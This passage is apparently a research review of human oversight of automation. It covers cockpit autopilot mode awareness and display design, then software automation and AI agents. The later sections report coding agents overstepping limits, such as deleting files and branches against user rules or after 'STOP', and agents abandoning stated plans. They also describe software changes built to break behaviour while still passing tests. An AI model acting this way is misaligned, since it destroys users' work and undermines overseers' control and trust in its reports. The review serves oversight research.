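Testing the claim that weak feedback leaves pilots with wrong mental models for years requires studies that follow the same pilots over time. In the most direct of these, *Measuring Change in Pilots’ Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, Hutchins (2007) observed and interviewed pilots during their first 18 months on the A320. Fifteen pilots took part at the start of training, and Hutchins interviewed 14 of them after a few months of airline flying, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months.

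He analysed which technical terms the pilots used and which they used together. The pilots first mastered "selected" modes, in which they set a target themselves. They took longer to master "managed" modes, in which the computer follows a programmed plan. The managed descent mode was especially hard. It calculates a path that satisfies the altitude and speed restrictions and lets the aircraft keep to its planned speeds with the engines at idle. After 18 months, pilots still didn't fully understand it. *Training Managed Descent Modes* similarly reports that conceptual problems arose most often in descent and approach.

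These results are better evidence of slow, incomplete learning than of permanent error. The pilots' mental models of the managed modes were still changing after 18 months, so some of the gaps may have closed later. The measure is indirect, because a pilot can use a mode well without describing it in the expected terms. More than half of the original group did not take part in the last interviews, and those who did may not have been typical.

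The project also showed that pilots learn from sources other than the displays. UC San Diego says it revealed a great deal about how a community of pilots builds and maintains knowledge of a new aircraft. A colleague's explanation can correct a misunderstanding that nothing in the cockpit would reveal, but colleagues can also pass on mistaken rules. The researchers worked with Airbus and an airline to redesign the computer lesson on managed descent, which is a more dependable way to reach every pilot than word of mouth.

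According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA followed a larger group of about 100 pilots from their first day of training until they had been flying the aircraft for 12 to 14 months. The study surveyed pilots' views, so it is better suited to tracking their confidence than their accuracy. Sarter and Woods showed that gaps in pilots' knowledge can remain after about a thousand hours of flying glass cockpits, but they tested each pilot only once.

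The direct evidence covers a year or two and does not isolate feedback as the cause. Rare events, recipe training and the complexity of the system would all produce some of the same gaps in knowledge. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could give two groups of new pilots the same training, have one fly with the old mode display and the other with a clearer one, and test both groups on the old display every year. If the pilots who had flown with the clearer display knew more of the exceptions, better feedback would have improved their learning.

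## Designing feedback that shows transitions before they happen

Woods and Sarter doubted that small changes to the existing mode annunciations would help much, and called for new displays. These should mark events and transitions clearly, show what should happen next and when, and form patterns that a pilot can check at a glance without reading and combining separate codes. Their model was the moving map, which shows the route ahead and the aircraft's place on it. They expected vertical navigation to need a similar picture of the vertical path, but thought this would be much harder to design because the path depends on time as well as position.

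### One altitude capture on two displays

In Everett Palmer's simulator study, an MD-88 was climbing and its autopilot was about to level it off at 5,000 feet when the captain turned the vertical speed wheel and unknowingly cancelled the level-off. The table uses this case to compare the text annunciations with a vertical profile, a side view of the path ahead. The MD-88 had no such profile, so the right-hand column describes what one would have to show.

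| Moment | Text annunciations | Vertical profile |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft climbs through 4,000 feet | Climb mode, with "ALT" to show that a capture is armed | Line rises ahead of the aircraft, then bends and levels at 5,000 |
| Autopilot starts the capture | Capture mode, and "ALT" disappears | Aircraft enters the bend |
| Captain turns the wheel | Vertical speed mode, still no "ALT" | Line straightens and crosses 5,000 |

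To learn from the text that the aircraft would not level off, the captain had to notice that "ALT" was missing and connect this with the vertical speed mode. Neither looks wrong alone, because "ALT" also disappears in a normal capture and vertical speed is an ordinary mode for a climb. The profile shows both facts as a single line that either flattens at 5,000 feet or crosses it. The captain would have had about 14 seconds to see the line crossing 5,000 feet before the aircraft reached that altitude.

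This works only if the software calculates the line from the active mode and any armed functions. A line drawn to the pilot's selected altitude would be simpler and nearly always look the same, but on this flight it would have levelled off at 5,000 feet while the aircraft flew through that altitude, reinforcing the captain's mistake. A correctly calculated line would also help pilots learn, because they could turn the wheel and immediately see the path change.

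Some evidence suggests that drawing the future path helps. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on showing people more of what automation is doing. Drone operators had better situation awareness when the display showed the drone's previous, present or projected flight path. In another experiment, people supervised a robot whose messages described what it had detected and what it was doing. Adding the purpose of each action, such as avoiding a collision, did not improve their awareness. Because these experiments used different tasks, they are only weak evidence that drawing what the automation will do next works better than describing it in words.

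A profile also does nothing for a pilot who isn't looking at it, so several researchers have worked on attracting attention.

### Vibrations and peripheral vision

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment in which Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested 21 flight instructors in a simulator. A third of them had only visual cues to changes in the automation, a third had only vibrations from a device on the wrist, and a third had both. Pilots with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the others noticed nearly all of them. For one kind of event, pilots with the vibrating device responded in about two seconds instead of five. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute gains 200 feet in those three seconds. For most other events, pilots with the device responded about a second faster.

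Mark Nikolic and Sarter tried using pilots' peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness, to help them notice mode transitions. Sarter describes their two designs in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. One was a more conspicuous version of the usual annunciation, and the other was a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more mode transitions with either design, and did no worse at following the flight path or noticing other traffic.

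Touch cues worked better than peripheral visual cues, especially when pilots were busy managing the automation. A follow-up experiment suggests one reason. People missed more peripheral cues when the background was moving and contained similar colours, as it usually does on a modern flight deck.

Both kinds of cue also conveyed a little about what had changed. In the touch experiment, vibrations on the inner and outer wrist stood for different transitions, and pilots misidentified 7 of 168 transitions, or about 4 percent. With the peripheral displays, which used colour to distinguish transitions, they misidentified only 1 of 576.

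These are large improvements, but the touch experiment had only seven pilots in each group, and detecting transitions was one of their assigned tasks. The group without vibrations noticed 83 percent of transitions, whereas the pilots in Björklund and colleagues' study never looked at the annunciation after 40 percent of them. Pilots who don't expect a test might benefit more from a vibration, because they would otherwise miss more transitions, or they might learn to ignore it. According to Ohio State University, pilots sometimes failed to feel the vibration while using that arm, and the aircraft's own vibration might interfere.

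Pilots may also notice a change and still not act on it. A vibration would only have made the nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing look sooner. The cues in these experiments signaled changes that had already happened. A designer could add a vibration ten seconds before an expected level-off, but if the level-off were cancelled, the pilot's only warning would be that no vibration came.

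### Putting the mode where pilots already look

On a Boeing 777, a pilot may need five steps to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle code and then has to remember whether that mode controls speed, because in some modes the autothrottle is engaged but doesn't control it. If the autothrottle isn't controlling speed, the pilot reads the pitch code, works out whether the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, and checks that the autopilot is on.

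In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2020), Li, Horn and colleagues tested a much simpler indication, a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched recordings of an approach to Gatwick with and without the borders. They had to call out every mode change, every 10 knots of speed change and every 100 feet of altitude change.

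With the borders, participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes, compared with 3.5 without them. The published sequence seems to contain six changes, so this would be an increase from 58 to 80 percent. Eye fixations were about a sixth shorter, and ratings of mental demand fell from 58 to 51 out of 100.

The borders put mode information on the airspeed and altitude, which pilots check far more often than the annunciations. That goes beyond making the codes brighter, so the result only seems to contradict Woods and Sarter's view that minor tuning of the annunciations would achieve little.

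Li and colleagues measured whether participants noticed a change in the text, but did not require them to know what it meant. The borders also show only the current state. On a 747 in "VNAV ALT", the border around the altitude would look normal, with nothing to show that the aircraft was going to miss its descent point.

A missing border may also be easy to overlook. Li and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 that hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, after its crew missed or misunderstood several mode changes. The autothrottle was not controlling the speed, so this design would have shown the airspeed without a border. A crew who knew the design well might have noticed, but only by spotting that something was missing, as the MD-88 captain did with "ALT". Li and colleagues also warn that a conspicuous border can distract pilots from other information, and that the new design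 might confuse pilots used to the old display.

### Feeling the automation's commands

A pilot flying by hand can feel how much correction is needed, but someone supervising automation usually sees only the result. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested in *Embodied Supervision* whether supervisors would do better if they could also feel the automation's commands.

A bar joined two handles so that they moved in the same way. A human operator, standing in for the automation, used one handle to make a cursor follow a moving target, while the participant rested a hand on the other. The participant's screen showed the cursor and three moving targets, and the participant had to identify which one the operator was following. The operator's target changed from time to time.

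The command is useful because it comes before the cursor's movement. A supervisor could estimate the target's position as

r = y + u/K.

Here y is the cursor's position, u is the speed the operator is commanding, and K is how strongly the operator reacts to an error. If the operator moves the cursor right at 8 units a second and K is 4 per second, the target is probably about 2 units right of the cursor. In a simulation, this estimate was about 30 percent more accurate than assuming the target was at the cursor.

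The experiment had ten participants, who did the task in three ways:

| Access to the command | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Saw the handle move | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Felt the handle move | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between seeing the handle and feeling it. The operator's performance also varied between conditions and strongly affected how easily participants could identify the target, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the conditions themselves. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that feeling a command is better than watching it, but weak evidence that feeling it is better than having no access to it.

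Some participants ignored the visible handle or found it distracting. The crews in the China Airlines 747 and fuel leak incidents similarly overlooked the control wheel, though it was turned in full view. Keeping a hand on the wheel might have helped, but a slow movement over two minutes may be harder to feel than the quick movements in this task.

### Showing more of what the automation is doing

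Some of the most realistic tests of transparency come from nuclear plants. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope plant simulator. The table combines that account with the results in van de Merwe and colleagues' review.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
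| Automation | Individual controllers, interlocks and protections | A program that carried out whole procedures |
| Added feedback | Activity shown beside each component, dedicated displays and spoken messages | Separate displays of the program's past, current and planned actions |
| Performance | Faster responses to faults, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No more goals achieved, and fewer deviations detected |
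| Awareness | Better only in experiment 2, when messages gave causes | No difference |
| Workload | Task seemed less complex | No difference |

In the first experiment, performance improved but measured awareness did not. Operators may have responded better without understanding more. Alternatively, the measure may have been poor, because operators rated their own awareness and such ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

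The third experiment's failure is hard to explain because the automation took over much more of the work at the same time as information about it moved from the plant's components to separate displays. Watching the program left operators less time to watch the plant, which could explain why they detected fewer deviations. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent, and their warning also matters for software agents.

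Among the 17 experiments in the review, the benefits were clearer when people had to judge the automation's proposals, or supervise it and intervene, than when they only watched. In several experiments, people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. In one experiment, people watching a robotic squad member understood it better and made better predictions, but there was little evidence from watching tasks that people also got better at spotting targets around the robot.

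Workload rose in only two experiments, and otherwise it stayed the same or fell. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they rated the physical demand higher, apparently because they had more text to read. Most of the evidence comes from students and other non-experts, though. Only four of the 17 studies used people who already did the job or drove the kind of vehicle involved.

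Eight of the experiments used the same framework, which divides transparency into levels: current status and plans, then reasons, then predictions and uncertainty. Their results are still hard to combine. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels. They also considered the evidence for the framework's predictions unconvincing.

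Two more recent studies of professionals reached different conclusions about workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload.

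Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that aviators did worse with a more transparent display of the automation. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four tasks at once in a simple computer simulation: responding to lights, following radio instructions, tracking a target and managing fuel. A program estimated their workload and could take over a task when the workload became too high. The display showed the program's state and reasons in half the sessions, and much less information in the other half. With the transparent display, the aviators had a higher workload, monitored the lights less well, and understood and predicted the situation less accurately.

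The difference may come from how much spare time people had. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so a fuller explanation was useful. The aviators already had four things to watch, and the transparent display added a fifth. This also fits the nuclear results, where feedback beside the components helped but separate displays did not.

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information in certain phases of flight or when the pilot asks for it. This approach is sensible for explanations, which a pilot can look up after noticing something odd. It would be a poor way to show transitions, because a pilot who doesn't know the mode has changed has no reason to ask.

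### Warnings that grow, and warnings that talk too much

Woods and Sarter preferred warnings that grow in stages to a single fixed threshold. A designer could base each stage on the time left before the automation reaches its limit:

time left = (limit − current effort) ÷ rate of increase

The controller in the earlier model of silent compensation had a limit of 10 units. Suppose a quiet caution comes on 60 seconds before it reaches that limit, and a louder warning 20 seconds before.

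| Growth of the disturbance | Effort at the caution | Effort at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 units a second | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 units a second | 4 | 8 |
| 1 unit a second | Immediate | Immediate |

The fastest disturbance uses up the whole limit in ten seconds, so both stages come on at once, six seconds before it reaches a fixed threshold of 6 units.

This method's weakness is that it depends on estimating the rate of increase, so a designer has to accept either some false alarms or some delay. If a gust makes the effort jump from 0 to 2 in one second, the software will predict that only four seconds are left and sound the warning. Averaging the rate over ten seconds would extend the prediction to 40 seconds, so the gust would cause only the quiet caution. But the warning for the fastest genuine disturbance would then come after about three seconds instead of immediately.

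Stages can also show degrees of certainty, as in the "likelihood alarms" Sarter describes, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. When people are busy, these work better than ordinary two-state alarms because they help people decide whether to interrupt what they're doing. That decision matters because interruptions can disrupt work. In a study Sarter cites, people who had to deal with an interruption immediately did so promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. People who could choose when to respond were more accurate on continuous tasks, but risked leaving the interruption too long.

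Even a good alarm can give mostly false warnings if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects 99 percent of such faults but also sounds on 1 percent of normal flights. Over a million flights, it would sound for 99 real faults and give about 10,000 false alarms. A crew who heard it would be right to think it was probably false, and after several false alarms they might respond slowly to a real one.

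Some nuisance alarms come from comparing a value with the wrong baseline. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give the example of marathon runners in hospital, whose normal resting heart rates can set off alarms for a slow pulse. Showing the current value next to the patient's usual one would make the false alarm obvious. They also recommend designing each signal in the context of the others, because signals can mask one another. Their fourteen design rules draw on 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, but they did not test whether displays that follow the rules improve performance.

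Woods and Sarter likewise argued that if cockpit designers answer each incident with a new light or sound, each addition may seem reasonable by itself, but crews end up with more data and find it harder to pick out what matters. They suggested working out how noticeable each signal should be, when it should appear and how much it should convey, and testing prototypes with crews while other things are happening. In their example, a warning that is useful in a quiet cruise might only make a crew with a serious emergency want to silence it.

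In Björklund and colleagues' study, limiting vibration signals to the mode changes the automation caused would have reduced the number of vibrations by 59 percent. But the crew at Strasbourg would then have felt no vibration, because the captain started the descent himself. A better filter would depend on the consequences of each change, although the software would need some information about what the crew intended to identify a surprising one.

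### Seeing a problem without being able to correct it

Christoffersen and Woods argue that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. A perfect display of the approach mode would not have helped the seven 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment who did not know how to disengage it and could only have switched the autopilot off.

Woods and Sarter report that studies in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation found that people and machines cooperate poorly when the operator can only leave the automation on or switch it off. Designers often treat the ability to switch it off as sufficient, which Woods and Sarter compare to a partner who says "either you do it or I'll do it". Automation left on works without the operator's knowledge of the situation. If the operator switches it off, they must take over the whole task at once, often when the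 situation is already getting worse.

A directable system lets operators intervene at different levels, either setting one part of a plan in detail or making a general correction and leaving the rest to the automation. On the MD-88, a captain who saw the line on the profile cross 5,000 feet might drag it back down, and the autopilot would arm whatever functions it needed. The captain would work with the path itself and would not have to remember which button restores a capture in each mode.

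The Army study provides some evidence that control can matter more than information. In half the sessions, the program took over a task without the aviator's approval, and in the rest it suggested doing so and the aviator decided. Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the choice, and this effect was about twice as large as that of the display. Vogl and colleagues found the best overall results when aviators had the opaque display and a choice.

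One likely reason is that people rarely miss a transition they have just approved. Asking for consent therefore gives operators some feedback as well as control, and a designer might use it for a few important transitions. Asking before every transition would be tiresome, because each request interrupts the pilot. It would also be dangerous when the pilot is incapacitated or there is no time to ask, as when an airliner's low-speed protection has to act.

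### Removing modes

Woods and Sarter wanted designers to build better displays to help operators cope with complicated automation, and also to make the automation simpler. They point out that no single person decides to make a cockpit complicated. Manufacturers add features and options over time to please different customers, and pilots have to manage the resulting complexity. Many airlines don't use or teach some of the modes on their aircraft, and modes that do the same thing have different names on different aircraft.

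Removing a mode can have a large effect because it also removes the transitions to and from it. With n modes, there are up to

n × (n − 1)

possible direct transitions. The five methods of changing altitude on an airliner could have up to 20 transitions between them. With four methods, the maximum is 12, so removing one-fifth of the modes removes two-fifths of the possible transitions. A real autopilot allows only some of these, but each one is something a pilot may have to learn.

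A simpler system also has an advantage over any display, because it protects pilots who aren't looking. At Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude at the wrong moment could idle the engines. If turning the altitude knob had never changed the mode by itself, pilots would not have needed a signal to avoid this. Simplification also takes none of the pilot's attention and leaves less to teach. Woods and Sarter give particularly high priority to reducing indirect mode changes and making them better match what pilots expect.

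Modes usually exist for a reason, though. An idle descent saves fuel, and an autopilot that stops holding a climb rate the aircraft can't sustain prevents a dangerous loss of speed. Without these functions, pilots would have to do the work themselves, perhaps less reliably. Airlines also disagree about which modes are basic, so a manufacturer that removes one may lose customers that rely on it. Existing aircraft would keep their old logic for decades, and pilots moving between old and new aircraft would have to remember both versions.

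Changing the logic can also create new traps, as John Rushby found when he checked the proposed repair to the MD-88's capture function. But a designer can test such a change on a computer before anyone flies it, which is easier than testing in advance whether a tired crew will notice a new display.

A designer can also make a system look simpler by hiding its automation without removing any. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which makes automation visible, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes it seem absent. Seeing-through transparency works well for someone steering a robot from a distance, who wants to think about the robot's surroundings and not the computer in between. But the designers of the 737 MAX's MCAS also intended it to be invisible to pilots, as their emails with the regulator show, and the aircraft looked simpler to its crews than it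 was.

None of these experiments compared a better display with a simpler autopilot, so the choice between them has to depend on the transition. If pilots never want a knob to idle the engines on final approach, removing that effect is safer than announcing it. But pilots want the automation to level the aircraft off at an assigned altitude while they do other things, so they need a display that shows whether it will.

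## AI agents and software automation: complete logs that are hard to follow

Software teams rarely lack data about their automation. A program can record every command it runs, with the time and the result. By contrast, the flight recorder in the Strasbourg crash did not store the autopilot's descent mode. If people fell behind automation mainly because they lacked data, software should be the easiest kind to supervise.

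### Incidents in software operations

The VOID is a public database of reports that companies publish after outages and other software failures. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 of them for terms such as "automated" and "load balancing". The search found 459 reports, which a first round of coding narrowed to 189. In about 75 percent of incidents involving automation, people had to step in to resolve the problem.

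In its announcement of the study, The VOID (2024) lists several ways automation hindered the responders. One was the retry storm, in which programs that get no answer from an overloaded service keep resending their requests and add to the overload. Automation also interacted unexpectedly with other components and interfered with access to logs and data, which can leave engineers unable to open even a complete log during an outage.

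When an incident is serious enough to write up, someone usually has to work out what the automation has been doing. The 75 percent figure doesn't show how often automation needs human help overall, because the database mostly lacks cases where automation fixed a fault before anyone noticed. Companies have little reason to publish reports on those.

*Making your Automation a Better Team Player* (Nolan, 2023) describes an incident at Grafana Labs that shows how hard automation can be to follow. The company used Kubernetes, a system that decides which programs run on which machines. Engineers started a new group of programs, which received the default priority, "medium". The older programs, which were serving customers, had no priority. The machines didn't have room for both groups, so Kubernetes removed one of the older programs. This set off a cascade that eventually removed every older program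 of that type.

The engineers could have looked up all of these settings, but to see the danger they would have had to compare two configurations, know how Kubernetes ranks a program with no priority, and check how much room was left. The problem was much like an indirect mode change in a cockpit.

Nolan recommends showing operators what the automation has done and what it will do next, in order and with all the settings, and letting them suspend or cancel it. Terraform, a tool for changing the setup of servers and networks, can list its changes before it makes them. But a preview can only include what its designers chose to pass on, and at Slack, Terraform kept engineers from seeing a critical warning from the service they were configuring.

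### Twenty thousand hours of agent activity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and uses each result to choose the next. Agents can work for long stretches between a person's glances, and many can work at once. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, covered a project in which about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. That makes

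950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours.

Suppose a reader could cover ten agent-hours of log in an hour, which allows six minutes for each. Working eight hours a day, the reader would need

19,950 ÷ (10 × 8) ≈ 250 days.

Reading a sample of the logs works well for common problems but will probably miss very rare ones. If something goes wrong in 1 percent of the agent-hours, a reader who spends a day on 80 randomly chosen ones has about a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If it goes wrong in only one agent-hour, the chance is about 0.4 percent.

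Even a reader with enough time to read the whole log would have to recognise which actions matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. This may be reasonable, but it changes which population the analysis represents, and the user might want to make that choice. The evidence for such a decision is scattered across messages, command results and files.

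Sun and colleagues wrote software that groups this evidence by what the agent was doing and links related activities. They then asked eight language models to find decisions that a user should check. In most settings, the models did better with the grouped evidence than with the original material. This fits the representation effect, but people might not benefit in the same way as the models did.

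### Thirty incidents with coding agents

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to cockpit incident reports is public complaints about coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) retrieved 1,161 candidate reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 reports and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent crossed a limit the user had relied on, or a control such as "stop" or "resume" did not work as the user expected.

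| Type of breakdown | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files in one particular way |
| Soft instruction treated as hard | 5 | A user asked to see old files before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current notes |
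| Unseen capability | 5 | The agent put the user's sign-in email address into ten saved changes |
| Broken hard control | 3 | The agent deleted a branch of a project although a rule against this was listed as active |

A coding agent reads a request, chooses an operation and runs it, and the user sees all of this as a single chat turn. Yan divides the process into six stages where a limit can fail: loading written instructions, checking permissions, displaying information, running the command, saving settings and other state, and recovering earlier work. Each stage accounts for four to six of the episodes. From the chat window, a user can't easily tell whether a program will block a forbidden action or the language model has only been instructed not to take it.

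The safety rules in the first row belonged to a Claude Code user who had put them in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent used a separate file-reading tool, but the agent was in a mode that told it to prefer typed commands for reading and writing files, so the rules never took effect. One command put an invisible character into a file. The user found out days later, when other software stopped treating the file as text, and by then the damaged file was in the backups too. A log of every command would not have made this obvious, because the user would have had to notice that the rules were absent.

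Stopping an agent did not always help either. One user typed "STOP" after an agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing but ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight. In the rest, the user did not intervene or the outcome was unclear.

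In 16 episodes, users noticed only after damage had occurred. In nine they noticed during the action, and in five after it but before any further effects. No report described a user noticing beforehand, but this was nearly inevitable because Yan included only cases in which an action or change had real consequences, which excluded any danger that a user spotted and prevented. The sample also favours well-documented incidents, and Yan coded it alone, so although the cases illustrate how control can fail, the counts are not evidence of how often it does.

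Yan proposes that interfaces should show where each permission applies, what a stop command has stopped, and which version of the work a recovery will restore. Nobody has yet tested whether such interfaces would have prevented these incidents.

### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Unseen transitions occur with AI agents. In one of Yan's cases, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing silently turned off a user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic found no problem. In another, a hidden per-task setting overrode the visible program-wide one, so the agent could not make deletions the user had authorised. Like pilots, users tend to discover problems from their effects.

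The comparison is weaker for predicting what the automation will do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes systems that carry out a policy fixed in advance from agents that generate a course of action as they run. An autopilot belongs to the first kind, and engineers can list its modes even if those modes are confusing.

Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, show what such a list makes possible. Their agents choose from a library of plans that people have written beforehand. Suppose a task has one plan with two actions and another with three. Counting the request and the choice of plan as steps, a complete run has either four steps or five. After the first action of the shorter plan, the display can show

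3 ÷ 4 = 75 percent complete.

If that action fails and the agent switches to the longer plan, the figure drops to 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent, from which the user can also see that something has gone wrong. This percentage can't be calculated for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes, because the total number of steps isn't known.

This objection applies to the language model's choices, but much less to the software around it. Permission settings, demo modes and file-loading rules are ordinary programs whose states engineers can list. Researchers could search those states for mismatches with a user's mental model, as Rushby did with the MD-88 autopilot. Many of Yan's cases of unclear enforcement arose in this software, so the cockpit methods may be more useful here than the novelty of AI agents suggests.

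Variable behaviour also makes it harder for users to learn what to expect from an agent. In another of Yan's episodes, a coding agent removed files by moving them to the trash, from which the user could have recovered them. Later in the same session, a command to move some folders failed, and the agent permanently deleted five projects. A user who had watched the first removal would reasonably but wrongly have expected the second to be recoverable too. Pilots also form false beliefs about autopilots, but an autopilot in the same state will respond the same way next time.

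One advantage agents have over autopilots is that they can describe their work in words. Norman's imaginary first officer was useful because he remarked that he was correcting more and more, and an agent could easily make such a remark. The remark's value depends on whether it is accurate and whether people check it.

### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before an action with lasting consequences. An approval prompt shows the operator a change before it happens, as Woods and Sarter wanted cockpit displays to do, but it often shows little about the effects. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in products people use show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code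 in the script to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better prompt could help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows why the user should refuse.

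Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
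| The same facts, linked and with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them directly tests the effect of observability separately from that of data availability. After statistical adjustment, the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points, but the evidence is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. It gave no advantage when the violation depended on a link across several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each prompt.

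Most of the improvement came from adding data. A reviewer cannot infer a file's history from a prompt that leaves it out. But the extra data more than doubled the time per decision and raised the volunteers' workload ratings from 27 to 44 out of 100.

Few people would spend that long on every prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned prompts off altogether to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The volunteers in the experiment had good reason to read the requests, since half were unsafe, but a developer who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has much less reason to read the next one.

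Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. Heavier use could explain this difference, since people who use agents more would hear of more incidents and face more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit or fatigue.

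Refusing an agent's request can leave the user just as uncertain. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, and the agent then carried on another way. The user could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit those refusals were meant to set.

Some products instead ask for approval of a whole plan, which means fewer interruptions, but agents don't always keep to their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 28 percent of their stated steps. Approving a plan is therefore a bit like checking the route in a flight management computer that may later switch to a different one.

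### Plans, action lists and passing tests

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. The first used an interface that showed the agent's plan, each action, a summary of each group of actions and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks at once. They and the agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets.

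In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items, but the browser showed two. The participant read the log and, like the *Royal Majesty*'s officers, trusted a clear display without checking it against anything else.

The second study tested three new displays on another twelve people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display organised around the requirements of the task. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable, which suggests that a sensible-looking process can mislead people if one step went wrong.

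The researchers then combined their findings in a new interface, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A third group, of twelve people, found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is still a concern for designers, because a display that makes checking feel easier may lead people to stop checking too soon.

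Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what prompts people to look more closely at an agent's work. Thirty-six participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with an obvious failure, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily caught the obvious failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and they remained highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed the defect. In earlier interviews, one user described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another said they didn't look at much of what it was doing unless something wasn't working.

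A passed test can remove the user's reason to look for problems. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Sun and colleagues showed the danger of this by making 500 changes to software, each of which broke some behaviour specified in the documentation but still passed the existing tests. In one example, a scoring program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. It would keep producing scores as usual, but they would no longer count only exact matches.

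### Whether agents' own summaries are accurate

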